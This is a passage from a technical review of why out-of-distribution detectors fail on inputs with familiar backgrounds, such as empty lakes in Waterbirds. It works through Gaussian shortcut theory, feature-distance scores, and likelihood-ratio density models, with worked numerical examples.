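The best possible classifier is linear, with weights $2\Sigma_\Phi^{-1}\mu_\Phi$ (Lemma 1). The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts its log-odds into a probability. If the classifier receives all the features separately, the weights are $2\mu_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ on the true signal and $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ on the scenery.

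The scenery gets zero weight only if its average is the same for both classes. A stronger true signal doesn't reduce the scenery's weight, because in this model the two are independent once the label is known.

### A shortcut with the same weight everywhere

Lemma 2 shows that a classifier may still rely on the background even if its weights must be optimal in every training environment at once. This requirement would be expected to prevent that, because the best weights on the background usually change between environments.

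Suppose the scenery has two features, open water and reeds, each with variance 1. Waterbirds average 2 on open water and 1 on reeds in coast photos, and 0 and 2.5 in marsh photos. Landbirds have the negatives of these averages. Open water therefore predicts the label on the coast but not at the marsh. But the combination 0.6 × water + 0.8 × reeds averages 2 for waterbirds in both places, so a classifier can give it the same weight in both.

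In general, the lemma concerns a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one in the space of scenery features that satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbf{p}^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. The optimal weight on the combined reading $\mathbf{p}^\top z_e$ is then $2\beta$ in every environment. To construct $\mathbf{p}$, Ming and colleagues take the shortest vector $q$ that satisfies $\mu_e^\top q = \sigma_e^2$ in all environments and divide it by its length, which gives $\beta = 1/\lVert q\rVert$. In the example, $q$ is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 2.

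Each environment adds one equation, and there are as many unknowns as scenery dimensions. A solution therefore exists if the environments' averages are linearly independent, which requires no more environments than dimensions. The example would have no solution if we added a third source of photographs, in which waterbirds average 3 on open water and 0 on reeds. The combination would average 1.8 there, and no other direction works for all three sources.

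### Confidence without a bird

Now take an image of an empty lake. Its scenery $z_e$ is familiar, but in place of a bird it has other content, $z_{\text{out}}$, which Ming and colleagues assume is orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. That means it points no more towards waterbirds than towards landbirds. The classifier from Lemma 2 then gives

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta\,\mathbf{p}^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

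The content $z_{\text{out}}$ has dropped out. However strange it is, it lies equally far from both classes, so it makes both class densities smaller by the same factor, and the classifier only uses their ratio. The scenery and the prior odds are all that is left. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, some scenery produces it, namely scenery with

$$\mathbf{p}^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

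A classifier that used only the true signal would give the same image the probability $\eta$, which is 50% if the classes are equally common. If 80% of the training images showed landbirds, even this classifier would be 80% confident that the empty lake shows a landbird.

Suppose the classes are equally common, all variances are 1, and photographs of empty lakes have the same distribution of scenery as waterbird photographs. Then $\mathbf{p}^\top z_e$ averages $\beta$ in both, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many of the empty lakes reach 99% confidence.

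| $\beta$ | Accuracy using the shortcut alone | $\mathbf{p}^\top z_e$ needed for 99% confidence | Share of empty lakes that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 4.60 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 2.30 | about 10% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 1.53 | about 49% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.15 | about 80% |

The share rises steeply because a larger $\beta$ both lowers the reading the classifier needs for 99% confidence and raises the reading a typical lake produces.

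### Why training keeps the shortcut

Lemma 3, which Ming and colleagues take from Rosenfeld and colleagues, compares a classifier that uses only the shortcut with one that uses only the true signal. The shortcut-only classifier makes fewer errors in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\,\beta > \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}}$$

provided the classes are not too unbalanced. The right-hand side is the strength of the true signal, meaning the distance of each class average from the midpoint in standard deviations. With a true signal of strength 1 and $\beta = 2$, the signal-only classifier is right 84.1% of the time and the shortcut-only classifier 97.7%.

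A classifier that uses both the bird and the background is more accurate still, at 98.7%, so training wouldn't discard the bird altogether. But ignoring the bird would lower accuracy by one percentage point, while ignoring the background would lower it by more than 14, so ordinary training favors the background far more strongly.

Rosenfeld and colleagues find that the condition is more likely to hold when there are far fewer environments than scenery dimensions. In their toy calculations, it held until the number of environments was close to the number of scenery dimensions minus the number of true-signal dimensions. Photographs have many scenery features, and datasets rarely record more than a few environments.

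### What the theorem leaves open

Lemma 2 applies only when there are no more environments than scenery dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with more environments, under mild conditions, a linear classifier whose weights are optimal in every environment can't use the scenery at all. The limit on environments matters less for the theorem, because ordinary training never requires the weights to be optimal in every environment. It can therefore use scenery that predicts the label on average, however many environments there are. The lemma matters more for training methods that do impose the requirement.

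The theorem also proves only that confidently classified inputs exist. With $\beta = 0.01$, some scenery still produces 99% confidence, but its reading would have to be about 230 standard deviations from zero, which no photograph would ever show. The shares in the table depend on the added assumption that empty lakes have the same scenery as waterbird photographs.

High confidence alone doesn't get an input past a detector, because the detector compares it with the confidence of familiar inputs. In the example with $\beta = 2$ and a true signal of strength 1, the log-odds for familiar waterbirds average 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. For empty lakes they average 8, with a standard deviation of 4. A softmax detector that accepts 95% of the birds would accept about 91% of the lakes. If the true signal had strength 3, the lakes would get the same confidence, but the birds' log-odds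 would average 26, and the detector would accept only about 6% of the lakes. How many lakes get past the detector therefore depends on how strong the shortcut is relative to the true signal, but the theorem's formula contains only the shortcut.

The assumption about $z_{\text{out}}$ is also an idealisation. Ming and colleagues add that the formula still holds if $z_{\text{out}}$ is random and independent of the label, which is true of the exact Bayesian probability for such inputs. But a trained classifier has fixed weights and would still multiply $z_{\text{out}}$ by its true-signal weights, so a boat that happened to look slightly like a duck would shift the output. Such shifts could raise or lower the classifier's confidence.

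The theorem covers only output probabilities. It doesn't determine the energy score, which also depends on the size of the logits, or distances in feature space, where an input could in principle stand out even when the classifier assigns one class a high probability.

### A simpler account

Zhang and Ranganath reach a similar conclusion without Gaussians or environments. Spurious OOD inputs differ from non-spurious ones only in having a familiar background $z$, so if detectors do worse on them, the cause must be how the classifier treats familiar backgrounds. Detectors could do worse if the classifier's output is nearly a function of the background alone, $f(x) \approx g(z)$. An empty lake would then get nearly the same output as a duck on a lake, while an indoor photograph could get a different output that a detector could catch.

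This account also explains why output-based detection gets worse as the correlation grows, since a stronger correlation makes $g(z)$ a better predictor of the label. It fits Ming and colleagues' finding that their networks labelled most empty scenes by their background.

The classifier doesn't rely only on the background, though. If it did, it would get every waterbird on land wrong, but the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained got 60.0% right in its worst group. A mixture of the bird and background cues, as in Lemma 2, fits better and also explains why birds on the wrong background get low confidence. With $\beta = 1$ and a true signal of strength 1, an average waterbird on land gets log-odds of 2 from the bird and −2 from the background, so the classifier is 50% confident. An average empty lake gets 2 from the background and nothing else, so the classifier is 88% confident. Zohrabi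 and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a decision boundary tilted by the shortcut, which gives the OOD input high confidence and the minority-group bird less.

Neither account explains why the energy score accepted most of the empty scenes even at r = 0.5, where $\beta$ is zero and $g(z)$ should be flat. Something other than the correlation must make the network's outputs on these scenes resemble its outputs on birds.

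### Doubt between classes and doubt about belonging to any

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation that doesn't depend on a shortcut. They distinguish label uncertainty (doubt about which known class is correct) from OOD uncertainty (doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution). Output-based methods measure label uncertainty and use it as a stand-in for OOD uncertainty.

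In the Gaussian model, the classifier is optimal for its training distribution, and its probabilities are exactly right for images that show one of the two kinds of bird. When it gives one kind a 99% probability for an image of an empty lake, that would be the correct probability if the image contained a bird of either kind. Better calibration on familiar images can't prevent this high confidence, because the probabilities of the known classes sum to one for every input.

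Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. When they showed it dogs, it confidently labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The training task had not rewarded it for learning what separates a dog from a truck.

They found the same failure in large models when they measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD collections: Yang and colleagues' new-class photographs, iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, and close-up images of textures. The softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. The maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities all averaged above 60%. The rates varied considerably by collection and model. On textures, the maximum logit accepted only about 49%. On the new-class photographs, the softmax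 probability accepted 83% with ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest model, ViT-G/14, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

On the texture collection's images of striped surfaces, all the output-based scores did about as well as random guessing. Li and colleagues show that a ResNet-50 was highly confident about many of these images, and that its uncertainty on them looked the same as on familiar photographs. This isn't clearly a shortcut failure, because ImageNet includes zebras, and stripes are part of the true signal for that class. A striped cloth may look more like part of a zebra than like a zebra's usual surroundings.

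A classifier can also be unsure about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that the classifier knows, so it is reasonably unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested only these photographs against the new-class ones, AUROC fell to about 60%. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, most errors on familiar inputs had low confidence, and the scores of these errors overlapped with those of OOD inputs.

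Li and colleagues ran one test on text, using a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model accepted at least 95% of the examples from a second dataset, but arguably it should, because that dataset has the same task and the same three labels. A third dataset, which pairs questions with possible answers, is a fairer test. The scores accepted 83% to 88% of its examples according to the results table, but above 92% according to the accompanying text.

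More elaborate measures of uncertainty don't necessarily help. Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much plausible versions of a classifier disagree, and they often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs are no rarer. When they approximated a Bayesian classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, its detection got worse with more training data and approached that of an ordinary classifier. The Gaussian model is the extreme case, where no uncertainty remains about the classifier's weights. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) have a classifier output a set of probability distributions to reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the data, but each distribution still divides all its probability among the known classes.

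Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to detect new ones is fundamentally flawed. Their argument shows that low uncertainty about the label never guarantees that an input is familiar. But in practice, inputs with uncertain labels are often also the ones whose familiarity is uncertain, which is why the softmax probability did much better than chance on the photographs Yang and colleagues used.

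Training on more classes also narrows the gap. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that the softmax score's AUROC rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy, up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, the training data mattered more, and AUROC on the new-class photographs jumped for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet, which is also the source of those photographs.

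## Why do feature-distance scores inherit the shortcut?

Softmax probabilities must sum to one, but distances can be large for every class at once, so a photograph of an empty lake could stand out from all the birds. Often it doesn't. The classifier's features may not encode whether a bird is present, because that isn't needed to tell the classes apart. Or only a few of the hundreds of features may encode it, and the lake's similarity to the training data in the others keeps the overall distance small.

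### Signals the classifier never learned

Every image in the Waterbirds training set contains a bird, so the presence of a bird doesn't help predict the label, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for representing it. This is true at every correlation strength, including r = 0.5. It may partly explain why even the energy score did badly there, since the network computes its logits from the same features.

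An earlier name for this problem is feature collapse. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a network that maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. In its toy example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little noise. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it can't distinguish an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$ from an ordinary one, although the input is nothing like the training data. The training loss is the same whether $x_2$ is a medical measurement, where a doctor would want a warning, or the surface temperature of a distant planet, which the network should ignore.

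A shortcut makes features more likely to lose the true signal. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this usually happens. Once a network can fit the majority examples confidently with the shortcut, the training loss on them flattens out, leaving little gradient for learning the true signal. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an input with the same features as a familiar one has the same distance to every class mean, so no choice of distance can separate them.

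van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show a collapse in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They also tested two larger models, trained on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers. Without any constraint on the features, AUROC was 0.498 for one model and 0.876 for the other. With a constraint that roughly preserves distances between inputs, both reached about 0.96.

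That comparison overstates how much an ordinary classifier would gain. The constrained and unconstrained models used different network designs, and their training objective contains a penalty that directly encourages collapse, which ordinary training lacks. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that such constraints can improve detection on simple image tasks but bring no significant gain on more complex ones. Preserving distances between images may also do little to separate spurious inputs. A duck on a lake and the same lake without the duck differ in relatively few pixels, so a network that preserved those distances would keep the two images close.

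Li and colleagues demonstrate that an ordinary classifier can lack the features needed to recognize a novel input. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of familiar images correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from trucks, and dogs share many of them. This example involves no shortcut, because the dogs resembled the cats themselves and not just their surroundings, but the missing features would have the same effect for a boat.

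Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the information needed to detect OOD inputs is missing from the features of larger networks. For four ImageNet classifiers and three OOD collections, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD features, using examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. On the harder collections the linear classifier still made errors on held-out images. Even with ViT-G/14, the largest model they tested, it fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the new-class photographs. A linear classifier can only find differences that a flat boundary separates, and a nearest-neighbour rule isn't limited in that way, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any feature-based method. Still, a detector that has never seen the OOD inputs is unlikely to do better.

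Features from earlier layers, where the network has discarded less of the input, also contain the background, so using them may not remove the shortcut. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for shortcut learning in audio classification, compares accuracy on familiar and out-of-distribution recordings at successive stages of two networks. Background sounds already caused a gap after the first stage, though it was smaller than the gap of roughly ten points at the final layer. The experiment measured classification, not novelty detection, so it shows only that earlier layers are not free of the shortcut.

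### Signals lost among hundreds of dimensions

Detection can also fail when the signal is present. Suppose a network produces 512 features, as ResNet-18 does, and they are Gaussian within each class. The Mahalanobis distance first whitens the features, which means transforming them so that they are independent and each has variance 1. For a familiar input, the squared distance to its class mean is then a sum of 512 squared standard normal values, with mean 512 and standard deviation 32. The threshold is set at about 566, which 95% of familiar inputs fall below.

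Suppose an OOD input looks ordinary in 511 of these directions but lies 5 standard deviations from the class mean in the remaining one. This displacement adds $5^2 = 25$ to the average squared distance, raising it to 537, with a standard deviation of about 34. The detector accepts about 81% of such inputs, while a detector that used only the informative direction would accept about 0.1%.

| Directions included in the distance | Share of these OOD inputs accepted |
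|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 512 | 81% |
| 2,048 | 89% |

The input is equally unusual in every row. Each added direction adds random variation but no information, so the 25 extra units matter less and less. With all 512 directions, the displacement would have to be nearly 11 standard deviations for the detector to catch 95% of these inputs.

The same arithmetic explains why non-spurious inputs are much easier to detect. A house number differs from a bird photograph in colours, textures and layout as well as subject. If it were displaced by 1 standard deviation in half of the 512 directions, the average squared distance would rise by 256 and the detector would almost never accept it. This fits the results of Ming and colleagues on Waterbirds, where the Mahalanobis score caught almost all the non-spurious inputs but missed most of the empty scenes. Zhang and Ranganath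 conclude that the features must contain information about the background, because otherwise spurious and non-spurious inputs would be about equally hard to detect.

The same dilution occurs in real features. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren et al., 2021) splits the Mahalanobis distance of a CIFAR-100 classifier into contributions from separate directions, ordered by how much the training features vary along them. CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away than familiar ones along the first 120 directions and about equally far along the rest. The later directions made up a large part of the total distance, and AUROC was 74.98%. In a simulation where the familiar and OOD data differed in only one dimension, the full distance reached an AUROC of 83.13%.

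Li and colleagues measured how much a detector could gain by ignoring the irrelevant directions. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and OOD features together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformer networks, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier trained on both kinds of data.

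A designer couldn't use this selection, because it depends on the OOD images. The best components also differ between OOD collections. For one transformer, keeping the top 32 components for the new-class photographs improved detection of those photographs but considerably worsened detection of textures and of the plants and animals in iNaturalist. Existing scores designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, such as ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, performed little or no better than the plain distance on the transformers.

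Some feature selection is possible using only the familiar classes, however. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, train a classifier to use only the most relevant features for each class and then apply the nearest-neighbour score. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, but the OOD images came from ordinary, unrelated datasets. On Waterbirds, the background is one of the features most relevant to the class, so this selection could well keep the background and discard features of the bird.

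### How each distance weighs the features

The Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight after whitening. If training shrinks the bird's contribution to the features by a factor of ten, the spread of the familiar birds along that direction also shrinks by ten, so an input that was 5 standard deviations away stays 5 standard deviations away. This no longer holds when something else varies in the same direction. Suppose the bird's contribution has shrunk from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1, and unrelated variation adds a standard deviation of 0.2. The total standard deviation is then about 0.22. The input's displacement has shrunk from 5 to 0.5, so it is now only about 2.2 standard deviations away.

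Euclidean distance does not rescale directions, so those with a large spread dominate it. This also applies to the nearest-neighbour score, which is a Euclidean distance between feature vectors of length one. The next table uses the earlier example with 512 directions and changes only the spread of the familiar inputs along the informative direction. The OOD input stays 5 standard deviations away along that direction.

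| Spread of the informative direction compared with the other 511 | Accepted by Mahalanobis distance | Accepted by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times wider | 81% | 0.1% |
| The same | 81% | 81% |
| Ten times narrower | 81% | 95% |

Neither distance is better in general. Euclidean distance works very well when the signal lies in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot, as it did for the first 120 directions that Ren and colleagues examined. It is useless when training has made the background vary widely and shrunk the signal. Sources differ on how much the number of dimensions alone harms nearest-neighbour scores. Ghosal and colleagues cite a classical result that distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions, but *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) found that this did not happen in real networks. Reducing the number of features helped one of its networks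 a great deal, while the other, a transformer with the same number of features, worked best without reduction.

Scores that use class means have another problem when the shortcut is correlated with the label. For example, an image could be described by two numbers, the first being 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird, and the second being 1 for water and −1 for land. If 90% of waterbirds are on water, the average waterbird is at (1, 0.8). An empty lake, at (0, 1), has a squared Euclidean distance of 1.04 from this average, while a waterbird on land, at (1, −1), has a squared distance of 3.24. The score therefore ranks the lake as more familiar than the bird. If half the waterbirds were on land, the average would be at (1, 0), and the squared distances would be 2 for the lake and 1 for the bird on land.

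The Mahalanobis distance makes the minority bird look even more unusual. When 90% of a class has the majority background, the background number has a standard deviation of only 0.6 within the class, so a waterbird on land is 3 standard deviations from the mean along that direction, compared with 1 when the backgrounds are balanced. Zohrabi and colleagues attribute the failure of simple class means to this skew towards the majority, and their detector gives minority groups separate means. Nearest neighbours avoid the skew without this correction, because a waterbird on land can be close to other waterbirds on land if the training set has enough of them. The original Waterbirds training set has 56, which is barely enough for a detector that uses the 50th neighbour.

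The skew probably explains only part of the failure, because the Mahalanobis distance did poorly in Zhang and Ranganath's tests even at r = 0.5, where the class means are not skewed.

### Training on the familiar classes

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network on the familiar classes, can reduce one of the two causes and worsen the other. It can remove irrelevant directions, which reduces dilution, but it can also remove directions that matter only for unfamiliar inputs.

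Ren and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC from 67.19% to 94.42% when separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. They suggest that fine-tuning removed disruptive features that the classes share. On Waterbirds, Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally worsened detection, and that feature-based scores lost the most.

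The number of classes may account for the difference. To separate 100 kinds of object, a network needs many features, and some of them will also distinguish new objects. Separating two kinds of bird takes far fewer features, and the network can rely largely on the background. The network that Zohrabi and colleagues started from had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its features gave the near-perfect nearest-neighbour score on Waterbirds before any fine-tuning. Those features therefore seem to have contained the information needed to detect the novel inputs, unless the pasted outlines explain that score.

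A detector's performance can fall during training even when the features still contain a useful signal. Ren and colleagues followed a classifier of DNA sequences whose Mahalanobis AUROC rose to 66.19% early in training and then dropped to 53.10%, while its test accuracy improved. The AUROC of their relative Mahalanobis distance rose over the same period and ended at 68.98%. Both scores used the same features, so the later features must still have contained a signal that the plain distance diluted.

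### Why subtracting the background distance backfires

The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant for diluted signals. In addition to a Gaussian for each class, it fits one Gaussian to all the training data, with mean $\hat{\mu}_0$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}_0$. It then subtracts the distance to the class from the distance to the training data as a whole:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \max_c \left[\mathrm{MD}_0(x) - \mathrm{MD}_c(x)\right]$$

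Here $\mathrm{MD}_0$ and $\mathrm{MD}_c$ are squared Mahalanobis distances. In directions that don't separate the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. Using the difference between the distances raised the AUROC from 83.13% to 100% in the simulation above and from 74.98% to 81.08% in the CIFAR experiment. In the tests by Zohrabi and colleagues, however, it did far worse than the plain distance on the three datasets with two classes, but better on the two with many classes.

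The formula suggests an explanation, which is an inference and not something that these experiments tested. Take two classes of equal size and whiten the features. Let $t$ be the input's position along the line through the two class means, which lie at $a$ and $-a$, and let $s^2$ be its squared distance from that line. The Gaussian for the whole training set differs from the class Gaussians only along the line, where its variance is $1 + a^2$. Therefore

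$$\mathrm{MD}_0 = s^2 + \frac{t^2}{1+a^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MD}_{\pm} = s^2 + (t \mp a)^2$$

and the score is

$$S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{t^2}{1+a^2} - (|t| - a)^2$$

The term $s^2$ cancels exactly, so an empty lake or a boat could lie any distance from the line between waterbirds and landbirds without changing its score. The score depends only on $t$, which also determines the log-odds of the best linear classifier. With two classes, the relative distance therefore uses the same information as the softmax, including whatever the background contributes to $t$.

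With more classes, more directions remain after the subtraction, up to one fewer than the number of classes. The limit is 23 for the 24 kinds of animal and 99 for the 100 ImageNet classes. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) relies on the related fact that projecting many features onto a small subspace loses nothing for classification. But detecting new classes may depend on the discarded directions.

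Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) prove in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* that the relative distance closely tracks the probability that an input belongs to a known cluster, under a model that also allows for new clusters. The proof assumes many examples per class and class means that are spread widely compared with the variation within each class. The model draws new classes from the same distribution as the known ones. That is plausible with 100 kinds of object, but two kinds of bird provide almost no information about how a boat would differ from them. Two class means also vary only along a single line, so the proof's assumption about their spread fails.

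One could test this explanation by scoring the two-class datasets with $s^2$ alone. If the explanation is right, most of the plain distance's advantage should remain.

### Would a perfect density estimate be enough?

Zhang and Ranganath concede that a detector can succeed even if its features contain background information, as long as they also contain everything needed to tell familiar from OOD inputs and the detector estimates the familiar features' density perfectly. On this view, the failures come from missing features and imperfect estimates. Background features make errors in the estimates matter more. If familiar and spurious inputs differ in only one dimension, the detector has to model that dimension very accurately, and which dimension that is isn't known in advance. An error in one dimension does little harm if the inputs differ in many. This is one of their arguments for a training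 penalty that removes the background from the features.

The estimates in common use are imperfect. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class has the same covariance, but Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a transformer's features and found systematically larger differences than chance would produce. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the lengths of the feature vectors also vary in ways the Gaussian model doesn't allow for, and that this degrades detection.

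Nearest neighbours avoid the Gaussian assumption but need a great deal of data. Ghosal and colleagues derive a bound for a density estimated from the $k$-th of $N$ training examples in $m$ dimensions. The error in the estimated gap between familiar and OOD inputs grows at most in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + k^{-1/2}$$

With $k = 50$ and the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, the first term is 0.63 in 10 dimensions and 0.99 in 512. A thousand times as many images would reduce it to 0.32 in 10 dimensions, but only to 0.98 in 512. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and real features probably vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so actual errors may be much smaller.

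Better estimation would not solve everything, however. In the example with 512 directions, the Gaussian was exactly right and the signal was present, but the detector still accepted 81% of the displaced inputs. Zhang and Ranganath's claim holds strictly only if the true density of familiar inputs is zero at the features of the OOD inputs, and a Gaussian density is never zero. The detector that accepted only 0.1% used information about where the OOD inputs would differ, not a better estimate of the familiar data.

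Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis distance does, then moved the estimated covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. The model fitted familiar photographs less and less well, but its AUROC on photographs of new classes rose steadily. With the identity matrix, the score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. This improvement would be expected if the new classes differ from the familiar ones mainly in directions where the familiar features already vary widely.

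## Do density models and label-free anomaly detectors avoid the problem?

Density models and label-free anomaly detectors mostly don't avoid the problem. A density model trains without labels, so it can't learn to associate water with the class "waterbird". But its score depends on every pixel, and the background fills most of the pixels in most photographs. A boat on a familiar kind of lake can therefore get as high a likelihood as many waterbird photographs.

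### How a familiar background hides a new object

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into background pixels $x_B$ and object pixels $x_S$ and treat the two parts as independent. The log-likelihood of the image is then a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(x_B) + \log p(x_S)$$

Suppose an image has 900 background pixels and 100 object pixels. Calm water is easier to predict than choppy water, so the average log-likelihood of a background pixel varies between images. If its standard deviation is 0.1 nats (the unit of log-likelihood for natural logarithms), the total over 900 pixels has a standard deviation of 90 nats. Suppose also that replacing a bird with a boat lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats per object pixel, or 50 nats in total.

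A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images has its threshold 1.645 standard deviations, or 148 nats, below their average log-likelihood. Images with boats average 50 nats below the familiar average. The detector flags a boat only if the background is another 98 nats less likely than usual, so it accepts about 86% of the boats. Its AUROC is 65%.

The boat itself is easy to recognise as new. If the log-likelihood of the object pixels varies by 10 nats between familiar images, a detector that scored only those pixels would accept about 0.04% of the boats as familiar. Higher resolution wouldn't help the whole-image score, because quadrupling the number of pixels would quadruple both the 90 and the 50.

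Backgrounds can push detection below chance. If the new images also have plainer backgrounds that add 0.1 nats of log-likelihood per pixel, they gain 90 nats and lose 50, and the AUROC falls to 38%.

### Density models that rank new images above familiar ones

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) reported such a reversal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Ren and colleagues confirmed the result with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The AUROC was 9.5%, so a house number received a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 image about nine times in ten. A model trained on pictures of clothing did about as badly with handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 8.9%. In that experiment, an image's likelihood had a correlation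 of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and the digits had high likelihoods because of their black backgrounds.

Normalizing flows are density models that turn an image into simple random noise through a series of reversible steps. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that they learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose transformations, rather than what is specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any photograph, so a flow can predict the pixels in a photograph of a house number well without having trained on one. Changing the architecture so that the flow learned more about the content of the images improved detection.

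These experiments show that features unrelated to the object can dominate the likelihood. They don't measure how often a density model accepts a boat on a familiar lake, because house numbers don't share backgrounds with the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

### Dividing the background out

Ren and colleagues propose to cancel the background with a second model. They train one density model, $p_\theta$, on the familiar data as usual. They train another, $p_{\theta_0}$, on copies in which they have replaced a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%, with other values. This damage should destroy the structure of objects but leave the general statistics of the background. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

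$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

The approximation holds if both models predict the background equally well. Ren later applied a similar correction, called the relative Mahalanobis distance, to classifier features.

The method also works on DNA, where base composition acts like a background. The share of bases that are G or C ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacterial genomes and strongly affects a sequence's likelihood. A sequence from an unknown bacterium can therefore look familiar just because of its base composition. Ren and colleagues treated ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as familiar, tuned the method on 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and tested it on 60 discovered later, using fragments of 250 base pairs. The density model was a recurrent network that predicts each base from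 the ones before it.

| Familiar data | New data | AUROC of the likelihood | AUROC of the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The ratio was roughly independent of base composition, which supports the explanation. On the bacteria it also beat the softmax probability (63.4%), the Mahalanobis distance (52.5%) and an ensemble of 20 classifiers (69.5%). But the improvement was much smaller than on images, and bacteria genetically close to the known classes were harder to detect. The image results also depend on some knowledge of OOD data, since Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other OOD sets, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10.

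How well this would work on boats depends on how well the second model separates scenery from objects. The table below continues the pixel example, with the object pixels varying by 10 nats between familiar images.

| What the ratio cancels | Boats accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| 90% of the background variation | 2% |
| 90% of the background variation and 30 of the boat's 50 nats | 56% |

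The last case could easily arise, because a model trained on damaged bird photographs may still assign a boat a lower likelihood than a bird. Subtracting its log-likelihood then also removes some of the evidence that the boat is out of distribution. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) finds that methods that train on perturbed inputs fail on certain OOD datasets, and proposes a likelihood ratio that needs only the original model.

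### Is the model wrong, or the question?

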